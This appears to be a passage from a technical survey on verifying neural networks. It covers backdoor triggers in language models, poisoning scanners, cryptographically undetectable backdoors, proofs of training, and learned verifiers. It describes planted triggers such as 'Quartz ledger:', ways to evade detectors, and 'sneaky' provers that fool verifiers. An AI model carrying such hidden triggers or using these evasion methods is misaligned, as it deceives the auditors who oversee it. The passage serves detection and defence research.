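Wu and colleagues tested the method on 100 networks. The verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. It proved nothing for about half. They inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not have the structure they had described. The mean guaranteed accuracy for the 55 that did was 91.7%.

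A verifier based on Stander and colleagues' explanation proved nothing for any network. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Stander and colleagues had supported it by changing parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, but it doesn't rule out another explanation that would give an equally tight bound.

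### Errors that add up

The models that find the largest number have only one layer and lack the blocks of ordinary neurons that most transformers contain. A well-known explanation of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 had not fully accounted for such blocks. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) found that this explanation satisfied a set of formal axioms, but noted that it did not fully capture the network's behaviour. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier work had not explained how the neurons produce the required values. It describes the neurons as performing numerical integration, or approximating an integral by a sum. Wu and colleagues note that this description makes it possible to bound the model's error in linear time.

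Larger models have a more basic problem, because an explanation is never exact and what it leaves out looks like noise. If there are 100 small errors of size 1 with random signs, their sum is usually around 10, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100. If another layer adds up 100 such sums, the total is usually around 100, but the proof has to allow for 10,000.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The model's attention weights come from multiplying four matrices. They could replace the product with a very simple matrix with little loss of accuracy. But calculating the product is a large part of the work, so they tried to simplify each of the four matrices first. This made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

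They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up in a real network. If so, understanding the network better would not shorten the proof. As one alternative, they suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. That might work for larger models, but it would give a heuristic estimate, not a proof.

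## A search for a hidden trigger in a language model

A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret *trigger*. Someone checking for a backdoor has to find behaviour that the model normally doesn't show, whereas a circuit search starts from behaviour that researchers have already seen. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples of it to the training data, called poisoning, or by tampering with the training program or the weights.

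In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of the models also learned to agree with whatever the user suggested if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", so they could say that Quito is the capital of Peru. Their answers to ordinary questions gave no sign of this.

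An auditor might want to certify any of four claims about such a model:

| Claim | What would certify it |
|---|---|
| This string works as a trigger | The string, because a checker can run the model on it |
| Somebody planted this string | Evidence about how the model came to have its weights |
| This string is the only trigger | The string, plus a proof that every other string fails |
| The model has no trigger | A proof that every string fails |

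Even the easiest of these takes more than one run of the model, because a single run shows only that the string works with one prompt. The trigger is supposed to make Khilar's models comply with any question. Khilar tested this on 96 prompts, which gives a statistical guarantee for the rest.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition showed how different a working trigger can be from a planted one. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, with versions of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Ten triggers led to each of 100 *payloads*, harmful strings for the model to output. In one example, an innocent sentence about investing made the model write a harmful computer command.

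The contestants had help that a real auditor would lack. They received the model's weights from before and after the triggers were planted, the full list of payloads, and all the triggers for 20 of those payloads. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe the search that won them first place on the smaller model and second on the larger. Their program repeatedly swapped *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a language model reads, in a starting text to make the payload more likely. It found a working string for every payload, but their official scores were 97% and 98% because rounding errors changed some outputs when the organisers ran the model on batches of a different size. Whether a string works can therefore depend on the machine, as with counterexamples for image classifiers.

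Nobody found the planted triggers. The organisers measured how closely each team's strings resembled them, and no team scored above 17%. Random inputs scored about 14–16%, because they share some tokens with the triggers by chance.

The search looked for strings that made the payload as likely as possible, but a small change to a planted trigger often made the payload even more likely. When Straznickas and colleagues started their program at a planted trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about 33% of the time. In a practice version of the model, only 5.5% of the planted triggers they tried were *local optima*, meaning that no small change made the payload more likely. A search that moves away from the planted trigger even when it starts there is unlikely to find it from anywhere else.

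The number of possible strings also makes accidental triggers likely. If only one in 10^30 of the roughly 10^47 possible ten-token strings produced a given payload, that payload would still have about 10^17 triggers, and the organisers planted only ten of them. All of them would produce the same output, so an auditor couldn't tell by running the model which ones were planted.

### Scanners that look for traces of poisoning

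A poisoned model also tends to memorise the training examples that planted its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that uses this tendency. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate 510 continuations. These often include whole poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.

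The scanner collects phrases that keep recurring and tests them on a few simple questions. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

- the model gives the phrase little weight when it processes the rest of the prompt
- its output becomes more predictable
- its output differs from its normal answer.

It then runs the model with the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

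Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contains the trigger. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. It missed the remaining backdoors because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low.

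The scanner provides a string that anyone can test only when it detects a backdoor, but a clean scan is still useful evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose 1 in 100 models has a backdoor of the first kind, and the scanner misses 5 in 41 of these and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan then lowers the chance of such a backdoor to about 1 in 800. However, testing 13 clean models is not enough to establish that false alarms are rare, because by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 23%.

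These figures also apply only to backdoors like those tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed trigger phrases that a model learned from poisoned data. They say they gave up formal guarantees to get a method that works on large models.

### Variants that also work

The trigger for the hostile sentence was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, five tokens in total. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried random selections of these tokens. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of these models a vertical bar alone was enough. Models with eight billion parameters often responded to three of the five tokens. Another family of models was less sensitive to such variants.

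This makes detection easier, since the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. It also means the planted trigger is usually not the only one. There are 16 ways to keep at least three of five tokens, and if all of them work, an operator who blocks only the full phrase leaves 15 triggers in place.

Nobody has an exact rule for which of these variants count as the same trigger, as there is for which lists describe the same route through a network. Some models also responded to words with similar meanings, and in one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the planted one at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore close variants of the trigger, which would make the trigger closer to unique and harder to find.

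A trigger can also be a condition rather than a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Many different messages meet this condition, so a claim that the trigger is unique would have to refer to the condition, not to any one message.

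To detect such backdoors, they train a second model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most where that behaviour begins. The difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when a prompt met the Harry Potter condition, and 3.7 when it was a near miss. This points the auditor to a topic but doesn't identify the exact condition. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak signs of memorised examples.

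### Reading a trigger from the weights

These scanners all run the suspect model. Khilar instead reads only its weights and compares them with those of the original model. The method then calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers would affect the processing of each of about 50,000 tokens.

The raw scores are almost useless, because any further training of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in a few clean models. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the token with the most unusual score was "ledger".

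Khilar fixed the method before running the final tests. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the trigger. The models were small, with about 360 million parameters each. The method identifies only one token, so the auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase and run the model to confirm it.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. One design put the backdoor in deeper layers than the method examines and disguised the layers before it. The method recovered none of the triggers in 16 such models. The disguise ruined the backdoor in four of them, but the backdoor still worked in the other 12. Training the model to keep the method's score low also defeated the method, without damaging the backdoor.

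The score measures a trace of the backdoor, not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might find the backdoors that these ones miss, but cryptography limits what they can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it get the opposite decision on any application by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

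A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Researchers have proved that such backdoors exist in two settings.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The backdoor is triggered by a digital signature, a string that is easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so the auditor would have to forge one to find even a single input where the two differ.

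If the auditor can also read the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the theorem covers only two simple designs, a method called random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. Both start from random numbers. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but chooses these numbers to contain a hidden pattern.

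Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the ReLU network, it is the *planted clique* problem, which is to tell whether someone has secretly made one group of people all friends with each other in a random network of friendships. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the theorem assumes that they are.

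The theorem also implies that no efficient program can certify most honest models as free of backdoors by reading their weights. Such a program would have to fail on every backdoored model, because a sound checker never accepts a certificate for a false claim. Running it would then distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. An honest model may still have a certificate, but finding it would take too long or require information that isn't in the weights, the data or the random numbers.

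### Which models the theorems cover

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) later extended these results to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The method adds random noise to some of the weights and hides the backdoor in it. Under an assumption related to planted clique, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with harmless noise.

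The comparison with a noisy classifier matters because ordinary training doesn't add this noise. An auditor could reject every model that seems to contain it, but would then reject harmless models too. The backdoor also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

For language models, the theory is weaker. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers some of them, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the construction also requires models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, which real models don't. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the 2022 idea to modern networks, but the original proofs don't carry over,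 so its backdoors are only conjectured to be undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a class of deep networks. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix with far fewer outputs than inputs. Some quite different inputs must give almost the same output because there are so many possible inputs. A dishonest trainer generates the matrix together with a vector z that can be added to any input with hardly any effect on the output. The network could then treat a dangerous input like a harmless one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

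The weights follow almost the same probability distribution with or without the backdoor, so nobody can reliably tell from them whether the trainer was honest, even with unlimited computing power. Matrices from honest trainers have such vectors too, but a dishonest trainer knows one. No certificate can therefore prove that these networks have no such vector. An auditor would want to know that nobody has the vector, and the weights don't contain that information.

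The same construction is a rare way to certify that somebody planted a backdoor. Only someone who generated the matrix with z could feasibly know z, so revealing z is strong evidence of having trained the model. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this evidence to prove ownership of the model.

They also report a weakness in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features. The backdoor is undetectable, but the key gives its owner no advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find changes to the input that are at least as effective as the ones the key provides.

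Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies on poisoned data alone cannot install a trigger condition that is too hard for a defender to learn. The proof assumes that the attacker affects training only through the labels of the examples, which mark whether each input should set off the backdoor. If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the model the condition, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too.

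Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret key was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An auditor who has never seen it triggered has none, and Kaneko treats detecting a backdoor as a separate question. The result also doesn't cover attackers who choose the weights or the random numbers, as the attackers in the 2022 theorem do.

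### Ruling out every small trigger

If the network is small and an auditor limits the size of the trigger, it becomes possible to prove that no such trigger exists. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, looked for triggers in networks that recognise handwritten digits. A trigger was a stamp of 3 by 3 pixels at a fixed place in the image. There are 676 places for the stamp and about 5 × 10²¹ ways to fill it in.

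For each place a stamp could go, the verifier takes the images one at a time and calculates which pixel values in the stamp could lead to the attacker's chosen label. If the conditions for different images contradict each other, no stamp in that place works on all of them, so the verifier can rule out the place without trying each stamp.

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks with each of the ten digits as the chosen label. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no stamp worked on every image in a test set of up to 100. For the smaller networks, this took between 14 seconds and almost six hours. The verifier doesn't write a proof for a separate checker, so users have to trust it and the commercial solver it relies on.

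A real trigger may fail on a few images, so Pham and Sun also give a statistical version. If a stamp works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the verifier can prove at most 41% of such sets safe. If it proves clearly more than that, no such stamp exists. The verifier covers every possible stamp, and only the choice of images is random. In one example, 95 sets were enough.

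With these settings, they ruled out a trigger for all ten labels in three of the six networks, and for nine labels in a fourth. When they lowered the required success rate to 80%, they found two working triggers in a network trained only on clean data. A model can therefore have a trigger even if nobody has tampered with it.

They also poisoned 45 networks with a white square. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and each time the search returned exactly that square. Recovering the planted trigger was much easier than in the 2023 challenge because the search had only nine pixels to choose. Finding the square doesn't prove that no other stamp worked.

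Even small triggers are hard to rule out in the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether a network has a trigger of a given size is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, like the hardest circuit searches. A trigger has to work on every input, so proving that none exists requires showing that every possible trigger fails on some input. An ordinary verifier checks one trigger at a time. No efficient method can decide every case with a modest number of calls to such a verifier, unless several complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

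Wurm also shows how a search can return false triggers. Many searches treat each part of the trigger as a continuous number. Suppose a network checks whether "u or not-u" is true, as it is for both u = 0 and u = 1. If the search can set u to 0.5, the network can evaluate both "u" and "not-u" as false, and the search reports a trigger that no real input can contain.

We could search a language model for a trigger by putting each of its 50,000 tokens in front of one prompt and running the model each time. At 1,000 runs a second, trying every pair of tokens with that one prompt would take a month, and trying every group of three would take about 4,000 years. Verifiers can avoid trying each case, but *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) says they can check for backdoors only in networks of up to roughly ten million parameters. It also warns that a malicious compiler can put a backdoor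 into a network after someone has verified it.

Users can sometimes block a trigger without finding it. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input, protects against a hidden trigger that changes the input only slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues, who analysed this defence, warn that it requires a known limit on the size of the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can prepare a larger trigger.

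### Evidence about the training

If an auditor can't establish from the weights that a model is clean, they can ask for evidence about how it was trained. Reading samples of the training data gives only weak evidence. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all documents are about equally long, an auditor would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it.

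A stronger approach is for the trainer to prove that running the agreed procedure on the agreed data produced these weights. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can plant their backdoors by tampering with those numbers alone. The auditor could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as one server is honest. This approach works when the customer only needs computing power, but it is much harder when the customer also relies on the trainer to decide how to train the model.

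A *zero-knowledge proof* can certify a computation without revealing private data or weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report how long such proofs take for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. For models with 3–13 billion parameters, proving one step of a method that trains only a small add-on takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between one and a half and three days, which is practical for an important model. If the same ratio applied to a month of full training, the proof would take about 80 years on the same hardware.

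Other kinds of evidence are easier to produce. Special hardware can certify the computation, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the training and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest. Replaying parts of the training from saved copies of the model gives only a statistical guarantee.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the trainer prove the model's test score instead of its training. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The trainer therefore can't tailor the model to the test, but a backdoor would stay hidden unless the auditor happened to include its trigger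 in the inputs.

A complete proof of training would rule out tampering with the weights or the random numbers, but not poisoned documents in the agreed data or triggers like the two that Pham and Sun found in a clean network.

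## Models trained to prove their own answers

In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer must commit to a model before the auditor chooses the test inputs. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, use the same order to check claims whose written proofs would be too long to read. A powerful program, the *prover*, makes a claim, and a much weaker one, the *verifier*, then asks randomly chosen questions and accepts the claim only if the answers are consistent.

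Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give a simple example. The prover claims that two networks of points differ however their points are relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they differ only in their labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network was picked, so any prover is right only half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is about one in a million. The verifier never has to search through the possible relabellings, which number about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty points.

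An interactive proof is complete if an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. It is sound if no prover, however powerful, has more than a small probability of getting a false claim accepted on any input.

### Proving that a formula has one solution

The *sum-check protocol* turns the formula into a polynomial so that random checks are likely to catch an error. This works because two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. Checking random steps of a written refutation is much less reliable. If one step in a million is wrong, 1,000 random checks have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

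Take the constraints from the first uniqueness example, "a or b", "not-a or b" and "a or not-b", whose only solution makes both variables true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The first constraint becomes a + b − ab, which is 0 if both variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. Translating the others the same way and multiplying all three gives

P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a + ab)(1 − b + ab).

P is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment, so adding its values over the four assignments gives the number of solutions. The prover claims that this sum is 1. Both programs keep only remainders after division by a large prime p, such as 2^61 − 1. They then proceed as follows:

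1. The prover adds up P over both values of b, leaves a open, and sends the result, 2a − a². The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 0 and 1, add up to 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5, where 2a − a² is −15. The prover sends P(5, b), which is (5 − 4b)(5b − 4)(1 + 4b). The verifier checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are −20 and 5, add up to −15.
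3. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 3, and works out P(5, 3) from the original formula. The result, −1001, has to match the prover's last polynomial.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that there are two solutions. The true polynomial, 2a − a², would fail the first check, so the prover has to send another, such as 2a. The two agree only at a = 0. If the verifier picks any other number, the prover has to defend a false value in the next round. The verifier will detect this with its own calculation at the end, unless its next random number is one where the false and true polynomials for that round agree. The polynomials in this example have degree at most 3, so two different ones agree at no more than three numbers. Over both rounds, the probability that the verifier accepts a false count is at most 6/p, or about 2.6 × 10^−18.

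Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved the general bound in Isabelle. The bound is the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by the number of values the verifier can choose from. They wanted a machine-checked proof because experts had made mistakes when analyzing similar systems, and one of those mistakes affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

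To show that a formula has only one solution, the protocol needs a prime larger than the number of possible assignments, because it confirms only the remainder when the number of solutions is divided by that prime. For example, a formula with 61 variables and no constraints has 2^61 solutions, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime 2^61 − 1. The protocol would correctly confirm that remainder, and a careless user would conclude that the formula has only one solution.

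### What the prover has to pay

With n variables, the protocol takes n rounds. The verifier checks a short polynomial in each round and evaluates the formula once at the end, even if the shortest written refutation is extremely long. NP and co-NP could still be different, because those classes concern fixed certificates and checkers that never make mistakes. Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. This class of questions, PSPACE, contains both NP and co-NP.

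In the textbook protocol, the prover still has to sum over all 2^n assignments of n variables, which is hopeless for 100 variables. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues instead built a prover into a solver that uses *binary decision diagrams*, which store a truth table compactly by merging its repeated parts.

Their protocol reduces P to ab by replacing every power such as a² with a, which has the same value when a is 0 or 1. The number of solutions is 2^n times the reduced polynomial's value when every variable is 1/2. For ab this is 4 · 1/4 = 1, and for the single constraint "a or b" it is 4 · 3/4 = 3. The prover's extra work grows only in proportion to the solver's work. In Couillard and colleagues' experiments, the verifier's running time was negligible and the probability of error was at most 10^−10.

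*iSMC* applies the same approach to checking hardware and software designs. With the prover limited to 15 minutes, the verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds. Proving took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving, but the solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, a standard tool that doesn't certify its answers.

Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that modern SAT solvers don't use decision diagrams, and they designed a protocol for an older SAT method. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any refutation that derives new clauses from old ones by *resolution*. For example, resolution derives "b or c" from "a or b" and "not-a or c". In tests on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was about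 1,000 times faster on the larger formulas than a program that reads the whole refutation. If the trend continued, about 50 kilobytes of messages would be enough to check a one-terabyte refutation, though the researchers call this extrapolation speculative.

The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver. The theory requires either two provers that can't communicate or one prover that answers some questions without access to earlier ones, and a verifier can't check whether either condition holds. The version used in the experiments skips one part of the protocol and doesn't check that the prover's data have the form of a refutation. Czerner and colleagues therefore consider such protocols suitable for catching errors but not for stopping attackers. The method doesn't yet handle DRAT proofs.

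Since checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than finding it, an ordinary certificate usually takes less computation than an interactive proof. An interactive proof makes sense if the refutation is too large to send, or if the user's computer is too weak to read it. But its transcript can't convince a third party, because anyone who knew the questions in advance could have made up the answers.

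### Training the prover

Programmers wrote all of these provers by hand. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a language model to be the prover. The model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions about it. People still write the verifier, for one particular task, and prove that it is sound. Two definitions describe how well the model does:

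- A model is *α-correct* if it gives the right answer to a random input with probability at least α.
- A model is *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answer to a random input with probability at least β.

If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a β-self-proving model is also (β − s)-correct. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can give a right answer and fail to prove it.

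Soundness covers every input and every model, including a malicious one that has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code. The model's success rate at proving its answers is only an average over a chosen distribution of inputs. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the model may fail to prove most of its answers, but the verifier will still reject wrong ones with the same high probability. Once the verifier accepts an answer, the user doesn't need to know how accurate the model is or whether the question resembles its training data.

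The basic definition assumes that every question has exactly one right answer. Amit and colleagues also allow for several, in which case the verifier's acceptance shows only that the answer is one of them. Certifying that it is the only one requires a specification that includes uniqueness and a verifier that can check it, for example with sum-check.

They propose two training methods. In one, *transcript learning*, the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of interactions that the verifier accepted, one token at a time. The records of these interactions must come from another prover, which has to be reasonably fast. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover's running time grows no faster than a power of the input size and the verifier's grows almost in proportion to that size.

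Sometimes it is easier to choose the proof first and build a question to match. For example, cryptographers sometimes need a prime p together with the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find if p is large. But they can start with factors such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, multiply them to get 210, add 1 and check that 211 is prime. A model trained on such questions may learn the quirks of how someone built them.

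The other method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, doesn't need records. The model generates an answer and a proof, the verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. A model whose attempts are never accepted has nothing to learn from, so it first needs some transcript learning.

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on greatest common divisors. They trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000. Each proof consisted of the two coefficients that certify the answer. They then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs:

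| Training | Correct | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Accepted transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model failed to prove almost four in ten of its correct answers, so a rejection was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Training with verifier feedback helped but took more than a month on one graphics processor. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's method to the transcripts worked better, and those runs took about 75 minutes each. The model writes these steps, which the verifier never sees, before the final coefficients. The models also proved some answers that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy out Euclid's method.

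This was an easy test of the idea. It shows that a model can learn to produce certificates, but on a task that an ordinary program does perfectly: Euclid's method always finds valid coefficients, almost instantly. The verifier also checks them without sending the model any further messages. Language models that write Lean proofs work on much harder problems, and Amit and colleagues count such systems as self-proving too. Their own method needs a separately trained model for each task.

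### When nobody can write the verifier

Many tasks have no formal specification. In an example from *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a powerful model writes code to meet a description in ordinary English, and a weaker but trusted model has to decide whether the code does. Nobody can write an exact verifier for this, but a network can learn to verify the code from labelled examples. In a *prover–verifier game*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the prover and verifier are both networks that learn by playing against each other.

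A learned verifier is usually reliable only on average, and a prover can exploit its errors. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong arguments, a prover that could test 500 unrelated wrong arguments on a copy of the verifier would have a 99% chance of finding one that passes.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training the verifier to reduce its worst-case error instead of its average error. They prove that in the original game, even with ideal players, a strategy can be best for the verifier without giving a valid proof system, and vice versa. Their own version allows many rounds of questions. In theory this extends what the verifier can check from NP to PSPACE, but training may not find the strategies that the theory describes.

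*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) aims for a learned verifier that, on most problems from a given distribution, accepts no false argument. On those problems, a prover can't get a false argument accepted, however many arguments it tries. In return, the verifier may reject some correct arguments.

The experiments so far show improvement but not soundness. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a "sneaky" one to write convincing wrong solutions. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also found the solutions easier to check.

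Other researchers let two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than when they questioned a single model, but only a little better than when they decided alone. Kenton's team had not trained the models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that such training made judges more accurate, while training a single model to argue its case did not.

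Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, had one language model, the verifier, question another, the prover, about its answers to difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When told to defend a wrong answer, the prover usually failed to convince the verifier, but a sound verifier would have to reject each such defence with high probability.

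A person can get a guarantee from questioning a model only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, checking a randomly chosen requirement against fixed records has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem. The guarantee also requires a limit on how often the person makes mistakes while checking.

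### Networks that serve as certificates

Engineers can also train a network to be the certificate for another system. For example, to show that a controller will always bring a drone to a steady hover, they can train the network to be a *Lyapunov function*. This function gives every state of the drone a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. If the function is continuous, it shows that the drone will approach the target from any state in a region it can't leave. As with the potentials that certified the cheapest route, one local condition covers every possible path.

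A Lyapunov function also certifies that the target is the only resting state in the region. If a drone were at rest in any other state, the function's value would stay constant instead of falling.

Training proposes a function, and a neural-network verifier tries to refute it. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a machine, and each step changes them to 2y and x/8. The training program tries functions of the form x² + c·y²:

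1. It proposes c = 1. The verifier finds the state (0, 1), which moves to (2, 0), so the value rises from 1 to 4. To avoid this, c has to be above 4.
2. It proposes c = 100. The verifier finds the state (1, 0), which moves to (0, 1/8), so the value rises from 1 to about 1.56. To avoid this, c has to be below 64.
3. It proposes c = 16. Each step now divides the value by exactly 4, so the verifier can prove that no counterexample exists.

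In practice the function is a neural network with many weights, and each counterexample goes into the training data for the next attempt. The controller is often a network too, and training can adjust both at once. A suitable function may exist even if the loop never ends.

In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used this loop to certify a controller for a pendulum, using a Lyapunov network with only six hidden neurons. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues certified controllers for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a state of six numbers. They used quick attacks to find counterexamples during training and left the full proof to α,β-CROWN. In 2025 Haoyu Li and colleagues reported verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, the solver Chang, Roohi and Gao had used.

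These proofs depend on the equations that describe the machine, so they don't cover a gust of wind that the equations leave out. States very close to the target are also difficult to check, because the function and its decrease both shrink towards zero there, and small numerical errors can hide a violation. Chang, Roohi and Gao excluded a small ball around the target, and without a separate argument for that ball, such a proof shows only that the machine gets close to the target.

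Users also have to trust the verifier, unless it writes proofs for a separate checker, as Marabou does.

### Proofs that a provider ran the stated model

A company that sells access to a large model could save money by secretly running a smaller one. A cryptographic proof of inference can rule this out. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each output, it sends a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced that output from the user's input.

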